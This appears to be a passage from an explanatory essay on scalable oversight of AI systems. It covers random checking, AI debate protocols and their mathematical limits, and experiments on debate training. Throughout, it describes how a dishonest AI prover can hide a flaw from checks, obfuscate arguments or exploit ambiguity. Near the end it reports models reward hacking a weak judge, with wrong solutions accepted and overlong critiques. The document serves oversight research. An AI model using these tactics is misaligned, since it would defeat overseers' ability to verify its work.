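Redundancy, which Chen and colleagues suggest as a way to make tasks robust, doesn't solve this. Suppose five people judge each of the 10,000 claims, and the program passes only if a majority approves every one. To hide a flaw, the prover has to falsify three answers out of 50,000 instead of one out of 10,000. That is a smaller share of the answers, so each random check is less likely to find a false one.

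More repetition doesn't help either. No matter how an overseer divides the questions among N claims, at least one claim gets no more than 1/N of them, and a prover can hide a flaw in that claim by falsifying those answers. Repetition protects against honest mistakes by reviewers, but not against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify.

Questions that each cover many claims would work better. If a security hole affected the correct answers to 5% of the questions, a prover would have to answer all of those questions falsely to hide it, and 59 checks would probably catch a false answer. But people might have to examine large parts of the program to answer each question. Testing the program on random inputs has a similar limit, because it readily finds a fault that affects 5% of inputs but will almost never find a back door that opens only for one secret password.

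### When the checker makes mistakes

So far, we have assumed that checking a false claim always exposes it. Suppose instead that a reviewer overlooks 20% of the false claims they check. If 5% of the claims are false, each check has a 4% chance of catching one, and the chance that 59 checks catch at least one drops from 95% to 91%. The overseer needs 74 checks to get back to 95%.

More checks also create more chances to reject a good output. If the reviewer wrongly fails 1% of true claims, and one failed claim is enough to reject the output, a perfect output passes 59 checks 55% of the time and 74 checks 48% of the time. One remedy is to have a second person review every failed claim, and to reject the output only if both people fail the same claim. If the two make independent mistakes at the same rates, 93 initial checks give a 95% chance of catching a false claim, and a perfect output passes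 about 99% of the time.

The robust protocols have a similar problem when the prover disagrees with the people who serve as the oracle, because the verifier rejects if even one sampled answer differs from the oracle's. An honest AI system that predicts human verdicts correctly 95% of the time would pass all 36 checks in a run of Guan and colleagues' protocol only about 16% of the time. The verifier could allow some disagreements, but only if the rate of honest disagreement is clearly below ε. Otherwise it can't distinguish an honest prover from one that has falsified just enough answers to change the output.

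A second reviewer doesn't help with mistakes that all reviewers share, such as overlooking a hidden liability that lawyers tend to miss. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies such errors as a weakness of debate. They are also a weakness of single-prover proofs that use human answers as the oracle, because the prover can exploit the errors without falsifying anything.

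*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a protocol for a person who may make mistakes when reviewing a language model's claim. Each check that passes adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold, and rejects it if a check fails or the threshold isn't reached within a fixed number of rounds. The chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, whatever the model does. If the threshold can be reached in the allowed rounds, the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. Neither guarantee requires the rounds to be independent, but both require reliable bounds on the error rates.

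For some tasks, part of these bounds follows from the structure of the problem. If a conference schedule has to meet J requirements and violates at least one, checking a random requirement finds a violation with probability at least 1/J. Matrix multiplication allows much better checks. Multiplying two 100-by-100 tables of numbers in the usual way takes a million multiplications. To check a claimed product, one can instead multiply a random column of 0s and 1s by the second table, multiply the result by the first, and compare that with the claimed product times the same column. This takes about 30,000 multiplications. If any entry in the claimed product is wrong, the two results differ with probability at least 1/2, so five independent checks all miss the error with probability at most 1/32.

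Small checks can also be easier to carry out correctly. The paper models a person's reliability as depending on expertise, effort and the difficulty of each check. In its matrix example, five randomised checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while direct multiplication with the same total effort doesn't. But the paper assumes the difficulty figures rather than measuring them in people. Judging whether a contract is fair also lacks the algebraic structure that makes the matrix check effective.

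In the paper's experiments, a second language model replaced the human reviewer on difficult science and exam questions. The answers this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, it rejected most arguments for deliberately wrong answers. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which Saunders and colleagues (2020) showed each human judge only one step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

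## Can an opposing AI choose the claim to check?

Random checks are a poor way to find a single false claim in a list of 10,000, but one check is enough if someone who knows which claim is false points it out. In AI debate, a second AI system does this, and it wins by exposing the first one's errors. Bob, for example, wins by leading the judge to the one illegal move in a long plan.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) give an example from code review in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the AI system that wrote a large change to a program, defends it against Bob. Bob says one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step to show the value is right. Bob objects to a step where the program calls a library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a different version from the one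 documented. The judge only has to look up the version number.

This works if Bob knows where the flaw is and can stop Alice from changing the subject, or the meaning of her words, when he gets close to it.

### Debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes what went wrong and how the team changed the rules. Two debaters who understood a tricky physics puzzle argued in front of a judge who did not. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other for a wrong one. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

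Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it, or answer with a new question. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

The team therefore made the debates recursive. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims, and the other may object to them. If the first debater contests an objection, the next round deals only with that claim and that objection. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate. Suppose the dishonest debater says that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater objects to the claim that there are five up to 10, and in the next round to the claim that there are two between 5 and 10. The judge then only has to see that 7 is the sole prime between 5 and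 10.

The rules did not say which objection to pursue when several were in dispute. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose, so the honest debater couldn't count on steering the debate to the weakest point and had to be ready to win on any disputed objection.

Even in the argument about primes, the dishonest debater can exploit an ambiguous phrase. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, there are two primes in the range after all, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one. The debater can leave the meaning open and switch to whichever reading avoids the current objection. In the physics debates, one debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The remaining ice does displace more water than before, but ice and trapped air together do not. The debater used "the iceberg"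 to mean the ice alone when defending one step, and the ice and air together when defending the next.

Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. Bob may question a copy of Alice saved when she made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob will attack, so it can't adapt its answer. If the copies answer consistently, Bob knows what Alice meant and can attack the step that fails under that meaning. Otherwise, he can show the judge the contradiction. This is easy with a language model, because a developer can remove the later messages from its input. With people, the team had to rely on good faith. It also designed a version, untested at the time, in which a teammate who had left the room came back to answer.

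In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers have certificates that a computer can check in exponential time. Both the PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

Another trick requires no false or ambiguous statements. The dishonest debater often broke the puzzle down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but together suggested the wrong answer, like the five true claims about bleach. An honest debater who may only attack individual claims can't win against this. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round, asking which answer to the main question is better given the claims on both sides. Bob can contest Alice's answer to that question and explain what her breakdown of the problem leaves out. The judge has to assess how the claims fit together, which is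 usually harder than looking up a version number.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Barnes ran into a deeper problem while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was sure that, without friction, both would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she knew this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

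Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these 1,000 statements is false. To identify it, he would have to know roughly where the smaller factor is. If he guesses, he will almost certainly pick a true statement, and Alice can then divide that range in the same way.

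An Alice who wants to defend a false statement F can build such arguments without any special mathematics. She picks a statement A that both debaters consider about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false: the first if A is false, the second if A is true. Neither debater knows which. Alice can defend either claim the same way, by using another uncertain statement to split it in two. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and they all look about equally plausible.

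A judge can't reject every long argument that fails if any one step is wrong, because honest arguments can be like that too. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments about the physics puzzles. Each was less than half complete and already had around 30 claims. To reach the right verdict, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim. The honest and dishonest cases look almost the same to the judge, because in both, one debater says a long argument is sound and the other says it contains a mistake but can't point to it.

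A commenter suggested that Bob could start a debate about whether Alice's argument is of this suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert may be suspicious because they have solved many physics problems and sense that this approach gets messy. Such a suspicion can be well founded but hard to defend step by step to someone who hasn't solved those problems.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is reliable only when an argument is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or so robust that it fails only if it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

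### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by giving up recursion. In their doubly-efficient debate, Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and names a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer hide a false claim behind sub-claims that nobody can assess. To argue that the large number is prime, she would have to write out a trial division for every possible factor, which would take longer than the age of the universe.

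The name means that the honest debater and the judge can both work efficiently. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She follows a written plan and excludes studies with clear flaws in their methods. For each study, she states the probability that a person would see such a flaw. If Bob disputes her figure of 3/4 for one study, human raters judge that study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

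The number of ratings needed to settle a dispute doesn't depend on the number of studies, but it can still be very large. The verdict must not be too sensitive to the raters' probabilities. If it changes by no more than those probabilities do, the constants in the proof require about 20 million ratings per dispute. If raters always give the same answer to the same question, a few queries are enough.

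The more serious limitation is the assumption that a complete argument exists and that Alice can write it out. In the code review example, she would need documentation explaining how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also left open what happens when the judge answers some questions incorrectly.

### Estimating instead of pointing

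Their 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, uses recursion again, but Bob no longer has to point to the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses the sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. If she has the direction right, her reward is proportional to the size of his error.

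Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true and still rate the original claim as false, because he knows that one of the ten is false. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Alice earns very little because she can't find a serious error in Bob's estimates, just as Bob couldn't find the flaw in her argument.

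Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose estimates she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. This Bob needs computation comparable to Alice's if each split has only a few sub-claims, but the amount grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a split.

The protocol can be unfair to an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true and depends on ten true sub-claims. A dishonest Bob rates each sub-claim as 90% likely and treats them as independent, which makes the original claim only 35% likely (0.9^10). Alice gains little by challenging any one of the ten ratings because each is only slightly wrong, even though Bob's estimate for the original claim is far too low. She can win reliably only if her argument is stable in the sense that the safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires.

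A false claim still tends to lose even if the argument for it is unstable. One way to make an argument stable is to support every step with several pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Protection against false claims then also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which the protocol can't check. If five studies all rely on the same faulty data set, the majority may support a false step.

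The guarantee also holds only on average. Training should lead Alice to answer nearly all questions correctly, but the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in some debates.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same kind of problem that gives a guarantee for each individual claim. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw or estimate any probabilities. Before the debate, all parties agree on a simple rule that turns answers to sub-claims into a verdict, such as "the claim is true if most of the sub-claims are". A round then goes as follows:

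1. Alice splits her claim into q sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must lead to her claim under the agreed rule.
2. Bob checks how sensitive the verdict is to mistakes in her answers. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit allows, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that he works out from the rule and from Alice's answers. The next round is about that sub-claim.

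After d rounds, a person judges the sub-claim that remains, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim about a statistical assumption is true if a majority of published papers support the assumption. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she says support the assumption, the chance that she misreported it is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4.

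Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. A single misreported paper would reverse the verdict, so Bob's chance of finding it on each draw may be as low as 1/50. To be certain of finding it, he would have to check all 50. Under the new protocol, he can win without checking them all by showing that the split is too sensitive.

### Measuring sensitivity

The measure that Bob uses is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Take Alice's answers as given, and call a set of sub-claims sensitive if reversing her answers to all of them would reverse the verdict. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ, and ρ is the smallest possible total weight in this linear programme:

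minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 for every sub-claim, and a total weight of at least 1 in every sensitive set.

Bob then draws sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's claim is false, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a sensitive set, because correcting all of them would reverse the verdict. That set has a weight of at least 1, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing one of them, even if he doesn't know which answers are wrong.

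In one example, Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support the assumption. Every sensitive set contains at least 17 of those 66, because reversing 16 would still leave a majority of 50. So Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and ρ is about 3.9. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support it, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

Bob's weights can differ. Suppose the rule also requires the AI agent's data to be genuine. That sub-claim could reverse the verdict by itself, so it needs a weight of 1, while each of the 66 papers still needs only 1/17. ρ is then about 4.9, so Bob asks about the data in roughly one debate out of five. The ε-robustness of Chen and colleagues corresponds to the special case where equal weights are enough, and ρ is then at most about 1/ε.

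As in the bakery example, ρ also has a dual definition, which puts weights on the sensitive sets instead of the sub-claims. ρ is the largest total weight the sets can have when those containing any given sub-claim have a total weight of at most 1. A high ρ means that there are many ways to reverse the verdict with little overlap between them, so no small group of checks covers them all.

### How much searching is left?

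If Alice's current claim is false and she splits it with a sensitivity of at most ρ, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false sub-claim. If every split meets that limit, the chance that he chooses a false sub-claim in all d rounds is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024. If each split has 99 sub-claims, the full argument has about 9.5 billion (99^5) claims at the bottom. About 3,070 debates, each ending with at most one human judgment, give a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once.

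An honest Alice never loses, as long as she can find splits that are not too sensitive and answer every sub-claim correctly. Honesty is therefore her best strategy whatever Bob does, and following the protocol is Bob's best strategy whatever Alice does. In prover-estimator debate, however, Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when neither side's best strategy depends on the other's.

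They also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same conditions. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the bottom are all different. A checker who sees the whole argument and asks people m questions can then tell a true claim from a false one with an advantage of at most m/ρ^d. To be right at least 90% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the checker needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions, or about 820 in the example.

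The proof uses the dual definition to show that, no matter how the checker spreads its questions, some set of answers would reverse the conclusion if changed but is rarely touched by the questions. If only those answers changed, the checker would usually get the same answers to its questions as before.

This lower bound treats human judgment as an oracle. Stronger results such as IP = PSPACE need a full description of the computation, which for human judgment would mean something like reading the code that produces a person's verdicts. Li and colleagues think that is implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about judgment would help, or whether a protocol could use Alice's computational limits.

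The protocol rejects some sound arguments. A plan that fails if any one of 500 claims is false has ρ = 500. If the limit is 4, Alice loses even if all 500 claims are true. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments at every step shouldn't depend on any single one of them. That is reasonable for a review of published studies. But one bad clause can ruin a contract, and that fragility comes from the contract itself rather than from Alice's argument.

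The protocol also assumes that someone can tell whether a split is valid, meaning that correct answers to the sub-claims would lead to the right verdict. The misleading framings from the 2019 debates are splits that fail this test. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify a split's validity, and they allow the rule to reject splits that might be valid but are hard to check. Bob can show that Alice's split is fragile, but if the validity check misses an omission, his random draw can only select sub-claims that Alice wrote.

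### When the judge is wrong

A long search for a flaw also requires a very reliable judge. In the example with 1,024 paths, an Alice who hides her flaw as well as possible loses about one debate in 1,000. If judges wrongly reject one true claim in 1,000, an honest Alice loses about as often. The overseer then can't tell the two apart, however many debates are run. The protocol in this form works only if the judge's error rate is well below 1/ρ^d.

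Errors can do even more damage when AI systems learn from the judge's verdicts. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who don't know at the start what the judge will accept. In each round they get a new question, propose an answer, exchange arguments and see the verdict, but never find out the true answer. If the judge is always right, the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes, where d depends on how many kinds of judge the debaters have to consider.

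Suppose the judge gives a wrong verdict in k rounds. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the true labels except in k rounds, the number of mistakes is about k plus terms that grow more slowly. In some cases of learning from debate, every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. If the judge errs in 1% of rounds, the learner's error rate may therefore stay at a multiple of 1% however long training continues. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised method that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

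Both of these results assume that the debaters cooperate to learn the truth. Debaters who try to beat each other can do worse, even when the judge never errs. In one constructed example, the true answer to nearly every question is "no", but the proposer can defend that answer against an opponent only by producing evidence that it has to guess. In the worst case, it answers half of all questions wrongly, while cooperating debaters in the same situation make at most one mistake.

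The usual goal of winning as often as possible also works poorly for the critic. Against a proposer that is always right and argues perfectly, a critic loses every round, so every strategy is equally good in the worst case. Lechner and colleagues suggest measuring the critic only by the rounds it could have won. In another example, this change reduces the expected number of mistakes from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total. These examples are small and artificial, and nobody has shown that real judges resemble them, but they show that a game that works well for checking answers may be a bad way to learn to give them.

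### Experiments with AI debaters

Early experiments with language models mostly used closed questions. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, on questions in mathematics, coding, logic and other fields. Each question came with two possible answers, one of them flawed, so nobody had to produce an answer. Debate had helped most in earlier work where the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains over consultancy when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

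In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) moved a step closer to open-ended work by letting the models produce their own answers. A proposer writes a program for one of 976 competition problems, or fills in the missing grid in one of 120 visual logic puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Another copy of the same model acts as a critic and says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In the baseline, the proposer argues for its answer without a critic. Unlike in many earlier experiments, no model has to defend an answer it considers wrong.

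Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by averaging two F1 measures, one for recognising correct answers and one for incorrect ones. They also read samples of the transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the answer itself. The table shows the results for five pairs of models.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself: without critic → with critic |
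|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less for itself once there was a critic and tended to summarise what the debaters had said. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate these explanations from the simpler one that debate works better with more capable models. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge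 had simpler instructions.

Where debate helped, the judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting many more right ones. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds left 94–99% of verdicts in these three pairs unchanged. This fits the idea that an opponent helps by pointing to something to check, such as an input on which the program fails. It gives less support to the hope that a longer exchange will lead a judge to flaws it could not otherwise assess, although these tasks may be too short to need one.

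While working with another coding benchmark, Elasky and colleagues also found cases where the debaters' arguments showed that the tests didn't match the written task, and they corrected the benchmark. A critic can therefore sometimes find a fault in the list of checks as well as in the answer.

Each puzzle has exactly one correct grid. In the programming task, any program that passes the tests is acceptable, but the judge still answers a yes-or-no question, whether a given program is correct, and the tests determine the right answer. Elasky and colleagues did not test tasks such as designing an experiment, where several answers may be good and some better than others.

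### Training with an opponent

A judge's weaknesses matter more when a model trains against them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a Google DeepMind experiment that trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems. Its only reward came from a judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, the judge saw only a solution, written by the model in the role of Alice. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play Bob, who wrote a critique that the judge saw alongside the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25.

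Without a critic, Alice soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the correct answers for much longer, and her accuracy held up. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

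The two-point difference at the peak is small. It matters more that accuracy did not fall afterwards, because on a task without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but another round of debate made up for this. Elasky and colleagues instead found that later rounds add nothing. The results differ perhaps because a model in training keeps finding new ways to mislead the judge.

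However, Bob could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a length limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost all problems, whether or not Alice was right, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques above a limit of at most 150 words. They think players will probably learn to exploit the judge in debate training unless the designers restrict them. But a word limit also penalises some valid critiques, since some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain.

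The paper also reports a less encouraging result from a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues. Their solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. The DeepMind researchers suspect the results differed because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could already mostly solve, and then limited how long it could reason.

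In both experiments, the researchers could recognise a spurious objection because every problem had a known final answer. The judge in the DeepMind experiment only had to decide whether the proposed answer was correct, and could ignore faults in the reasoning that led to it. If the task had been to write a research plan, Bob could have objected that the plan omitted an important control experiment, and the researchers would have had no answer key to show whether the omission mattered.
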